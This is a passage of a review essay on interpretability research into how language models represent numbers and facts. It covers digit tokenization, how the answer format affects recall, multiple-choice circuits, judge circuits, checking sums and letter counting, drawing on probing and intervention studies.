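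When two numbers are added, the tens digits are nearly enough to determine the carry into the hundreds, failing in only one sum in ten. With four numbers, the units can carry 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the tens digits don't determine the carry when their total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in three sums in ten.

How much a one-digit lookahead reduces accuracy depends on how the model guesses when the lookahead leaves a carry undecided. If the model tossed a coin in every undecided case, it would get the carry into the hundreds wrong in 5% of sums of two numbers and 15% of sums of four. If it knew how likely each carry from the units was and always picked the likelier outcome, it would be wrong about 5% of the time in both. A one-digit lookahead therefore makes sums of more numbers much harder only if the model also guesses badly. Adding four digits in a column may also cause errors.

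Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this limit could be an example of the brittleness that may arise when no loss term directly rewards looking ahead, but they leave testing this idea to future work.

### Digits as angles on a circle

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) also starts from models' errors. The errors are often spread across the digits, so an answer can be off by a hundred and still have the right tens and units. If a model stored the value of a number imprecisely, its wrong answers should instead cluster around the right one, such as 577 or 580 when the answer is 578.

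Using probes and interventions, Levy and Geva found that models represent each digit separately, as a position on a circle where 9 is next to 0. If the ten digits are evenly spaced, they are 36 degrees apart, and a model would represent 347 as angles of 108, 144 and 252 degrees.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used a probe made for this shape. It learns two directions, w₁ and w₂, and measures how far the model's state x extends along each. The two measurements give a point on a plane, and the probe converts the point's angle into a digit:

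θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = 10 × θ / 2π

On such a circle, adding digits means adding angles. For 7 + 6, the angles 252 and 216 degrees add to 468, a full turn plus 108 degrees, which is the angle for 3. The angle gives the right digit but no longer shows that the sum went past 10. This could be why the units group in *Modular Arithmetic* transferred the digit but not the carry, though this is only a guess.

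### Interchangeable codes for numbers

*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) argues that different models learn interchangeable representations of numbers that are consistent across layers and contexts. This seems at first to conflict with the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

One study first examined the vectors that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families assign to number tokens before any computation. It measured how similar the vectors were for every pair of numbers in each model, then compared the pattern of similarities between models. The patterns matched better for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. The study also broke the number vectors down into waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line, and the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the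 models.

Next, they trained probes based on such waves to read input numbers from the models' internal states. The numbers appeared in word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes. In most cases, the probes identified numbers absent from their training data with over 90% accuracy. A probe trained on all but one of a model's layers could usually read the remaining layer with 95–100% accuracy, unless it was the first or last. Context mattered more for the probes than the headline claim implies, because probes trained only on bare equations transferred less well to ordinary text than probes trained on ordinary text did to equations.

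The three model families in the study all have whole-number tokens, so its comparison "across models" covers only models that split numbers in the same way. The study includes no digit-token model, in which a number like 347 would need three vectors. The comparison shows that the vectors are arranged similarly across models, but not that a state from one model would work in another.

The study's closest test to digit tokens used long numbers that Llama 3.2 1B has to split into several tokens. At a number's last token, a probe could identify the piece just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for earlier pieces and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. So a model can gather a split number into one state, at least when there are only a few pieces.

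### Input codes and computed results

The wave code and the digit circles are largely compatible. A circle for the units digit repeats every 10 numbers, one for the tens digit every 100, and one for the hundreds digit every 1,000, so a probe built from waves could probably decode digit circles too. The probe's success therefore does not show that the model stores the value as a whole.

The larger difference is in what the studies measured. Štefánik and colleagues mostly decoded numbers that were already in the text, while *Modular Arithmetic* looked for digits that the model had yet to write. A model can have a stable code for numbers in the text and still not compute upcoming digits until it needs them.

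Sun and colleagues found both stages in Gemma 2 2B, a digit-token model with 26 layers. By layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two numbers being added with 88–100% accuracy. The first digit of the sum appeared much later. At the equals sign, states for different first digits were still mixed together in layer 15 but formed a clear circle by layer 25, and the circular probe read the digit with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Sun and colleagues looked only at the first digit of the sum, so their results don't show whether the later digits were also present.

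Štefánik and colleagues also probed Llama 3.2 3B for computed results. When the model answered correctly, their probes could read the results of additions and subtractions almost perfectly before the model wrote them. The probes were less accurate on multiplication and division, and on problems that the model got wrong. In 94.4% of wrong divisions, the correct result was readable at some layer but did not reach the output. That figure is generous, because the probe needed to succeed at only one layer. But removing any one of three suspect layers reduced division errors by 27–64%, so those layers seem to cause some of the mistakes.

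The two lines of work are therefore compatible. Models with the same kind of tokens represent input numbers in similar ways, but we cannot infer from this which digits of the answer are present at the equals sign. It is unclear whether digit-token models share the same input code, because the evidence for interchangeability does not include them.

### Comparing numbers in different notations

Splitting also changes with notation. A model with whole-number tokens reads 580 as one token but needs several for 5.7 × 10². *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested whether models can tell which of two numbers written in these notations is larger. The models answered reliably when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right only 50–70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Linear probes on the last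 token of the question were far more accurate. The table shows the results by type of tokenizer.

| Model | Number tokens | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Digits | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Digits | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Digits | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Digits | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Up to three digits | 57.8% | 95.6% |
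| Llama 3.1 8B | Up to three digits | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Up to three digits | 53.4% | 93.5% |

Models of both kinds show a large gap between how well the probe does and how well the model answers. The probe did slightly better on every digit-token model than on any of the others, but there are only seven models and several are related, so this could easily be a coincidence.

The gap is partly a result of the set-up. The models were given one worked example before they answered, while the probes were trained on the task. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, so their scores of about 50% reflect that bias more than failed comparisons. Training the models on the task as well raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe's error to the training loss raised it to 95%. Better internal representations may therefore help, but the researchers never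 altered the internal states while a model was answering, so it's unclear whether models without this extra training use the information the probe reads.

The study also provides evidence on whether a model represents size along the same direction in different notations. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the numbers' size on a logarithmic scale. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. So one direction works for both notations, but training on a single notation doesn't find it. A researcher who trained probes on only one notation at a time could have concluded that the model has no shared code for size.

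### One number split two ways in the same model

Splitting the same text differently for a single model avoids the confounds of comparing two models. Sah did this after a failed experiment with a calculator circuit he had built directly into the weights of Granite 4.2 3B. The first version of the circuit wrote its results one digit per token, although Granite normally uses tokens of up to three digits, and accuracy on 60 grade-school word problems fell from 68% to 37%.

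The circuit calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the modified model newly got wrong, but Granite then misread the results. In five problems it inserted a decimal point, turning 64 into 6.4, for example. In nine it copied the wrong digits, and in four it started to treat correct results as doubtful. When Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in Granite's usual pieces, accuracy rose to 70%. The same kind of circuit caused no such drop in Qwen 3.5 4B, which already splits numbers into single digits.

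To rule out the circuit as the cause, Sah gave the unmodified Granite identical text and changed only how the last number was split. When 1245 was split into 1 and 245, the model correctly divided it by 15 to get 83, but when it was split into single digits, the model wrote "1.2.4.5 / 15" and answered 1.2.4. In a second example, the model treated 5 × 250 = 1250 as correct when the result was split into 1 and 250, but as wrong when each digit was a separate token.

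This is direct evidence that token splitting alone can change what a model writes next, but it consists of only two examples, both from problems where the modified model had already failed. Granite's input rarely contains numbers split into single digits, so the test may show mainly that unfamiliar input disrupts its output. Digit tokens don't always harm a model trained on larger pieces, however. Dutulescu and colleagues cite work by Singh and Strouse (2024) in which splitting numbers into single digits improved arithmetic in models that normally use three-digit pieces, as did forming the pieces from the right instead of the left. Sah's test changed the input and did not examine internal states, so it doesn't show how the model would compute an answer it had to write digit by digit.

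### How often researchers report tokenization

Most research on numerical reasoning does not account for these differences. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of four major computational linguistics conferences, selected by words such as "math" and "number" in their titles. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers. Another 83 compared digit-token models with whole-number models without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind, and 6 used models whose tokenizers Baeumel and colleagues could not determine.

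Baeumel and colleagues classified the papers themselves and have a stake in the result, but whether a paper mentions tokenization is fairly easy to check. The survey does not show that any of the 83 papers reached a wrong conclusion, since the effect on a given comparison may be small. But without knowing how the models tokenize numbers, a reader can't tell whether one model reasons better about numbers or had an easier output task. Baeumel and colleagues recommend reporting number tokenization alongside architecture, size and training data, and limiting claims about a model's internal mechanisms to models with the same kind of tokenization.

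## Experiments that change only the answer format

Researchers can avoid the confounds of comparing different models by testing one model on the same fact and changing only the answer format. For example, they can ask the model to name Kenya's continent, choose it from lettered options, or answer yes or no to whether Kenya is in Africa.

The answer format could change how the model recalls or calculates the hidden quantity, or it could change only how the model converts that quantity into the required word or symbol. If only the conversion changes, the model should represent the quantity in the same way in every format, and altering that representation should affect every kind of answer.

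The answer format also affects how much a model writes before it answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer without visible reasoning. The models reasoned anyway, least often on yes-or-no questions and most often on open ones. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its replies to open questions. Most of the studies below avoid this complication by examining the model's state, or the probabilities of its answers, before it writes anything.

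### One fact as a noun, an adjective or a code

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-3B (36 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Gemma-3-4B (34 layers). They named two countries in each prompt, such as Kenya and China, and asked for the continent of the first or the second. The model had to answer with a noun, an adjective or a code. When it had to use a code, the prompt included a key (Africa = dax, Asia = wug, Europe = blicket). No prompt gave either country's continent, so the model had to recall it.

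To isolate the continent, they recorded the state at the last token of six prompts, two for each continent. They averaged the states for each continent and subtracted the average of all six. This gives three vectors, which lie in a plane because they add up to zero. Moving a state within this plane changes which continent it resembles. If h is the state and μ the overall average, then

continent content = P(h − μ)

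where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the plane. Subtracting this content from h deletes it and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The model then finishes its forward pass from the altered state.

Wei and colleagues measured the right answer's lead over the other country's continent, in log-probability per token, and how much the deletion reduced it. They compared this reduction with the largest average reduction from eight random changes of the same length. For noun answers, the deletion reduced the lead more than the random changes did at every layer from 27 onward in Qwen, 14 onward in Llama and 18 onward in Gemma.

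The continent appears gradually in Qwen's state. On questions about a single country, the state was closer to the right continent than to a wrong one in 70% of cases at layer 21 (chance is 50%), 97% at layer 28 and 100% only at layer 33. Deleting the content became harmful several layers before layer 33.

Next they tested whether the content found with noun answers also works in the other formats. They took an adjective question about Kenya and changed the state to

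h + (Asia average − Africa average)

using averages from noun questions only. In all three models, the answer shifted from African towards Asian. The lead of the right answer fell by 15.72 more than under the random changes in Qwen, 19.78 in Llama and 46.09 in Gemma. These figures come from 12 questions per model, and their scales are not comparable between models.

The same change rarely worked on codes. Wei and colleagues gave each model six code tables and counted only those the model could use without a mistake, which left five for Qwen, four for Llama and two for Gemma. The change passed their test with one of Qwen's tables and none of the others. They conclude that noun and adjective answers share a component that depends on the output.

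This result is hard to interpret because of the layers they chose. They made the change at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, layer 33 of 34 in Gemma and layer 28 of 28 in Llama. After Llama's last layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into token probabilities. A change there can move the answer from African to Asian only if the directions that produce "Asia" and "Asian" are similar, and that similarity is little evidence of how the model stores the fact. There is also no reason to expect the change to turn dax into wug, because no layer remains in which the model could look up the code.

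The experiment therefore fits the view that the format changes only conversion, but doesn't establish that view. Making the same change at the layers where the content first matters would be a better test. If the answer then changed from dax to wug, the code version would have to use the same content as the noun version.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, made a similar change at seven depths, though with only one kind of answer. Rana averaged a model's states over all questions to which it gave the same answer, such as Argentina. When the model got a question wrong, Rana moved the state from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. 90% of the way through the network, this corrected 83–97% of the errors in four models, while random moves of the same size corrected 2–4%. Before a certain layer, 47–71% of the way through depending on the model, Rana's change corrected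 at most 1%.

These averages also worked across types of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, averages from one type (such as people's citizenship) identified the model's answers to other types (such as where a film is from) 91% of the time, compared with 94% for averages from all types. The answers could also still be identified 94% of the time after Rana removed the directions that write their names. Rana points out that the state could still contain a plan to write a particular word, because such a plan could lie along other directions.

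### Choosing an option and writing its letter

In multiple choice, the model has to find the right option and then write the letter next to it. Experiments on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters suggest the following sequence:

1. As the model reads the options, its state at the end of each one comes to indicate whether that option is right.
2. After the last option, the position of the winning option is readable.
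3. At the end of the prompt, attention brings in the winner and binds it to its letter.
4. Later layers raise the probability of that letter until it is the most likely next token.

Most of what is known about the last two steps comes from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). In one task, models read "Corn is yellow" and had to choose corn's colour from four lettered options. Every model could write the colour without error, so any mistakes in the lettered version came from handling the options. A model has to learn to handle options separately. Olmo 7B's accuracy rose from near chance to near-perfect between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

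To find where the choice takes effect, the researchers made two versions of a question, with the right option at A in one and at B in the other. They copied the last token's state from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 or later switched the answer from A to B, mainly because of a single attention head in layer 24. The answer letter did not become likely until a few layers later. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 promoted the right letter, while the feed-forward networks promoted all four letters about equally.

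Changing the letters delayed the process. When the options were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letter only at layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered when Wiegreffe and colleagues copied states from a prompt with lettered options into one with numbered options, keeping the right option in the same place. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the position of the right option and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position.

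They examined only the last token, so they would have missed a choice made earlier in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026) looked at earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. Because options normally come in the order A, B, C, D, the probe could have been detecting either the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the options in place. The probe then found only the chosen option's position at the end of the options, and only its letter just before the answer.

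Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use these signals. They took two versions of a question whose right answer had a different letter in each, and copied only the signal that marks an option as right from one version to the other. When they matched the options by letter, the mark moved to a wrong option and Llama's answer largely followed. This produced 75–87% of the difference in the answer's score between the two versions in Llama, and 38–45% in Qwen. Matching the options by content had almost no such effect. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied to the letter, but a simpler explanation is that matching by content replaces the right option's mark with the same option's mark from the other version, so hardly anything changes.

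Copying the readable winner, however, had a negligible effect at the end of the options and a strong effect only at the opening bracket after "Answer:", the last token before the letter. The evidence that models select an option before they reach the answer is therefore incomplete. The model may use the marks on the individual options only when it reaches the answer, and the winner that is readable earlier may be a by-product.

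In these experiments, relabelling the options changed conversion but not the choice of option. They don't show that retrieval works the same way in multiple-choice and open questions. A model that sees "yellow" among the options can check it against the question, but when an open question asks for a fact, the model has to produce the answer from memory.

### Wrong choices despite a readable right answer

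A model can also choose the wrong option while its state contains information about the right one. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the state just before the answer. The knowledge probe predicted the right option, and the prediction probe predicted the option the model would choose. The table shows the model's accuracy and how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe scored.

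| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gain from probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (bias about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (science and maths) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

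The directions used by the two probes were 60–80 degrees apart in the middle layers and almost perpendicular in the later ones. Park and colleagues then changed the state as little as possible to make the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. The change was not mainly along the directions that write the option letters. Directions taken from TruthfulQA, where the options have numbers, also helped on BBQ-Age, where the options have letters. The wrong choice therefore seems to arise before the model converts it into a symbol.

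It is less clear that the probe reads knowledge that the model fails to use. Park and colleagues trained the probe on labelled questions from each benchmark, so it could learn what kind of answer tends to be right there. In about half of BBQ's questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. On the two BBQ benchmarks, Llama chose that option 13–27% of the time and the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe could learn to prefer this option without understanding the question any better. On the benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, where such patterns should help less, the gap between the probe and the model was mostly close to zero.

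These measurements compare what is readable with what the model chooses within one format. In the one test across formats, applying the same change to open questions had a small effect. It raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%, made almost no difference on BBQ-Age, and slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8k.

### Recognizing a name and recalling it

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, compared probing, selection and free generation in 18 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. They collected the names of mythological figures from ten cultures in 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god. For probing, the model read a sentence like "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god", and a probe classified the figure by culture. For selection, the model picked a given culture's figure from ten that fill the same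 role. For free generation, the model had to write the name itself.

| Model | Probe | Selection | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but lose it when they generate the answer. Guessing explains little of the difference between selection and generation. If a model identified some of the answers and picked at random among ten options for the rest, a score of 0.67 would mean that it identified about 63% of the answers.

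The three measures test different knowledge. The probe sentence contains the name, so the model only has to connect Zeus with Greece. The selection prompt also includes the name among the options. Only free generation requires the model to produce a name it hasn't been given, using the culture and the role. Someone may know that a name is Finnish without being able to recall it when asked for the Finnish sky god. A name's spelling is also a strong clue to its culture. A classifier given only the letters scored 0.60, so the model's state added 0.19 on average.

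The errors don't look like suppressed knowledge either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers started with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If the model had retrieved the right name and a more famous one had then displaced it, we would expect the same famous name to recur. Scattered answers look more like failed recall. The selection task does provide some evidence of displacement, since 49% of the errors on Roman figures were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if errors were random.

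The study therefore shows a large difference between recognition and recall, but not that the models had retrieved the names they failed to write, so the format may well have changed retrieval.

In three of the four models Rana tested, 52–60% of the wrong answers to open questions were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right answer in multiple choice in at least three of four option orders. In Llama-3.2-1B the share was 6%, about the 5% that independent guessing would produce. In near misses, the model's state on the open question was fairly close to the average state for the right answer at the layer where answers become readable. This closeness separated near misses from other errors with a score of 0.75–0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model apparently represented the right answer but gave another, and listing the options may change which one it picks. Rana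 did not record the models' states during multiple choice, so this explanation is untested.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the form of a request can affect retrieval. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), one model first learned capitals only from statements like "The capital of A is B", while another also saw them in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B". Both then learned new capitals from identical statements and could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all of them, but they differed in how well they could retrieve the new capitals through the other forms. The required answer is the same word in every form, so a difference in conversion can't easily explain this.

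Answer length may matter too. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared the circuits that models use for the same fact in short and long answers. On all six measures, the circuits were more similar for facts that a model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one. Models may answer inconsistently because they retrieve the fact differently in each format. But a wrong answer could also make the circuit look different, so the comparison doesn't show whether retrieval or conversion changed.

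### Ratings and yes-or-no verdicts

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output, and the grade can depend on the scale. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on the same pair.

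Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings and another for verdicts on the same items in five models. The two circuits shared a part in the middle and later layers, then split into separate branches made up mostly of attention heads in the last layers. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only verdicts. Disabling the shared part destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, disabling it did no more damage to factual knowledge than disabling random parts of the same size.

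They conclude that the model forms one judgment and that the format changes only how that judgment is converted into an answer. Among these studies, theirs makes the clearest case for that view, although the evidence varies by model. On two of the five tasks, the circuit found in Gemma-3-12B recovered almost none of the model's ratings. The lake example isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a model could reasonably treat a similarity rating of 3 as too low for a yes.

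### Computing a sum and checking one

Models are usually better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that this is partly because checking only requires choosing between a few tokens, such as true and false. But some models are better at doing simple sums than at checking them.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could judge if solutions to short word problems were valid. A wrong solution might read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models recognized 61–99% of such cases, counting a case only if they also accepted the correct version. When the final answer repeated the error and gave Jane 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12% right, and the other models also had great difficulty. Yet all four models got every sum right when they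 computed it themselves.

The models mostly check whether the two numbers match. Attention heads in the lower and middle layers, including one in layer 12 of Qwen's 28, compare the digits of the stated sum with those of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. They copied the activations of six such heads from a prompt in which the numbers disagreed into one in which both numbers contained the same error. This changed Qwen's verdicts, but copying the activations of six other heads did not.

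The model computes the right sum, but too late for this check. Probes could read the sum only in the higher layers. A head in layer 12 receives only what earlier layers have computed, even when it attends to previous tokens, so it can't use a result that appears around layer 22.

Bertolazzi and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the result at an earlier layer. Qwen reads numbers digit by digit, and all the sums were between 10 and 19, so at the 1 of the incorrect 16, the model is about to predict the second digit, which should be 3. The researchers added the state after layer 22 at that token to layer 1 at the next token, the 6. The middle layers could then compare the digit in the text with the one the model had predicted. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

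Changing the answer format affected more than conversion. The model computes 13 in both tasks, but its verdict depends mainly on whether two written numbers match. This counts against the strongest format-independence claim, that every format relies on the same components.

The order of the layers explains the failure, but a model could still avoid it. Heads above layer 22 could compare the computed result with the stated one, and a model trained more on checking sums might learn to do this. Letting the model redo the sum in writing should also help, because the 13 would then be in the text, where the middle layers can compare it with the 16.

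## Decoding by position: question tokens against answer tokens

In the experiment on checking sums, the network computed the right result, but only above the layers that would have used it. Position in the text limits a model in a similar way. If a prompt gives a sentence and then asks whether it is grammatical, the model's hidden states at the sentence's tokens cannot reflect the question, so any computation that depends on the question has to happen at later tokens. If the question comes first, the model could apply it while reading the sentence.

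To test whether the request affects where a quantity can be decoded, researchers train probes for that quantity at several positions and vary the request. Information that stays readable at the input under every request is part of how the model encodes the text, but information that appears under only one request must come from something that request triggers. This could be a calculation or the retrieval of a stored value.

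### One verdict, two positions

*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used five yes-or-no tasks with 5,000 items each. Models had to judge whether a text was grammatical, contained a stereotype, made sense, fitted common knowledge, or ended with a correct statement about a short story. One item that should get a "no" reads "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child."

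Waldis and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They varied the prompt, putting the instruction before the text to be judged, putting it after, or replacing it with four solved examples. At each layer, they averaged the states over all tokens of that text and trained a linear probe to predict the correct verdict from the average. They did the same for the output tokens.

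| Measurement | Judged text | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variation in probe accuracy across arrangements | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation of probe accuracy with the model's own accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy under an unrelated instruction | −2.0 points | −10.0 points |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares rankings. Each case is one model doing one task with one arrangement. A τ of 0.62 means that in about 81% of pairs of cases, ignoring ties, the case with the better output probe also had the better answers. For probes on the judged text, the figure was about 43%.

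Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model produces its answer and hardly affect how it processes the text. The unrelated instruction, which asked whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times, is good evidence for this. The model no longer needed to judge grammar or plausibility, but probes for the original verdict found almost as much information about it in the text states as before, while much more of it disappeared from the output.

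The correlations are weaker evidence. The −0.15 correlation comes from pooling tasks of very different difficulty. Across individual items within each task, the text probes correlated with the model's answers at 0.15 to 0.37, compared with 0.22 to 0.70 for the output probes.

The output probes may also be partly reading the answer off the token, since the description of the method suggests that the output tokens are the written "yes" or "no". In that case, a high correlation with the answers would be weak evidence of how the model reached them. The output probes agreed with the answers most in the early layers, where a state contains little besides the identity of its own token.

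Accuracy can also drop without a similar drop in output information. When the instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but the probe results at both positions changed little. Here the models seem to have formed much the same judgment and converted it into the wrong word.

### Blocking the instruction

Waldis and colleagues also cut the attention links from the instruction to later tokens to find out how information from the instruction reaches the answer. The instruction came first in these tests.

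Cutting only the instruction's links to the judged text lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on average, while cutting its links to all later tokens lowered it by 58.0 points. Probe accuracy on the text fell by 0.8 points in both cases, and probe accuracy on the output fell by 3.0 points under the full cut. The models therefore rely on the instruction mainly through later tokens that attend to it directly, and much less through its effect on how they process the text.

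Most of the 58-point drop must come from replies that were neither "yes" nor "no", because the instruction to answer that way was out of reach. With the instruction first, the models got about 66% right, so the full cut left them at about 8%. Random yes-or-no answers would score around 50%. The drop therefore does not measure how much judgment the models lost. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

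The effect of the partial cut varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. Accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar, hardly changed on the two plausibility tasks, and rose by 6 points on the short stories. For grammar, then, it does matter that the model has access to the instruction while it reads the text.

### Counting letters at the word and at the answer

Spelling is a useful test case because a word's letters do not depend on the question, and the model does not receive them directly. A common word like "apple" may be a single token, with no separate input for each letter.

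In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1.

Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they read the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. For Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues compared three positions:

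- at single tokens within the word, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers
- at the word's last token, it was above 80%
- at the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, it stayed below 80%

They conclude that the model encodes the count but loses part of it on the way to the answer. Only the last two figures support this, because the single-token probes had the easier task of predicting how often the letter occurs in that one token rather than in the whole word.

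A probe could also get many counts right from word length alone, because words with three of the same letter tend to be long. Datta and colleagues kept the test words separate from the training words, which prevents memorization but not this shortcut.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such shortcuts can matter. In the paper's first counting task, a simple predictor got 68% right from the word's length, the queried letter and the set of letters in the word. Probes on the models' states beat it in only 2 of 16 models. Acharya and colleagues then chose words so that length, repeated letters and the queried letter no longer revealed the count. The simple predictor's accuracy dropped to 40%, and the probes beat it in 14 models. So models do represent letter counts, but a raw accuracy of 80% overstates how well they represent them.

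### What the question adds

The main experiment by Acharya and colleagues separates what a model encodes about a word from what it adds when asked about it. They tested 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven character tasks. For each word, they compared a question, such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, with a neutral sentence, *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* They trained linear probes on the word's own tokens and on the final token of the prompt.

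The table shows by how many percentage points the probes beat the best simple predictor, averaged over the models. This baseline can be high. For example, knowing only a word's length and which letters it contains is enough to name its last letter 55% of the time.

| Property | Word, neutral sentence | Final token, neutral sentence | Final token, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
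| Last letter | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

Models thus hold letter information at the word's tokens whether or not the prompt asks for it. The token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, already contain 73% of the signal for the last letter and 82% of the signal for the most frequent letter. Part of this signal may reflect token identity. Many words share a final token like "ing", so a probe can learn that this token means a last letter of g without relying on a more general code for spelling.

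Asking the question adds a signal at the final token that is larger in larger models. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the difference between the question and the neutral sentence grew by about 13 points for the last letter and 19 points for the most frequent letter. This growth came from the second half of the layers, with none in the first quarter. The information stored at the word did not grow reliably with model size.

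When probed for the last letter, Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.7 points above the baseline at the final token, less than the 30.7 at the word. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 43.4 at the final token, more than the 34.4 at the word. Large models therefore do more than copy what a linear probe can find at the word. They could be computing something, combining information from several tokens of the word, or putting existing information into a form that is easier to read. Acharya and colleagues don't determine which of these happens.

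Most of the added signal depends on the specific question. For the last letter, about 70% of the effect required a question about the last letter, while a different question about the word's characters contributed only 8%. The rest came from using a prompt that called for any kind of answer. For the most frequent letter, however, the matching question contributed 40% and a different character question 38%, so part of that signal seems to be used for questions about letters in general.

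These results limit how far the information loss reported by Datta and colleagues generalizes. A 3-billion-parameter model may well have less information at the answer than at the word, but larger models can have more at the answer. It is unclear whether this applies to counting. On the redesigned counting task, about half the signal remained at the final token when no question was asked, and the question's effect did not grow significantly with model size.

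Waldis and colleagues also found that information about the verdict grew more at the output than at the judged text, by 46% compared with 30% between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models. Unlike the store of letters, the states at the judged text did improve with model size. One likely reason is that a model can keep a token's spelling in a lookup table, but it has to combine several words to judge whether a sentence makes sense.

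### Reading states through the vocabulary

Unlike probes, some tools need no labelled examples, because they translate a state into the model's vocabulary. The best known is the logit lens, which takes a state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's state into token scores, producing a ranked list of tokens.

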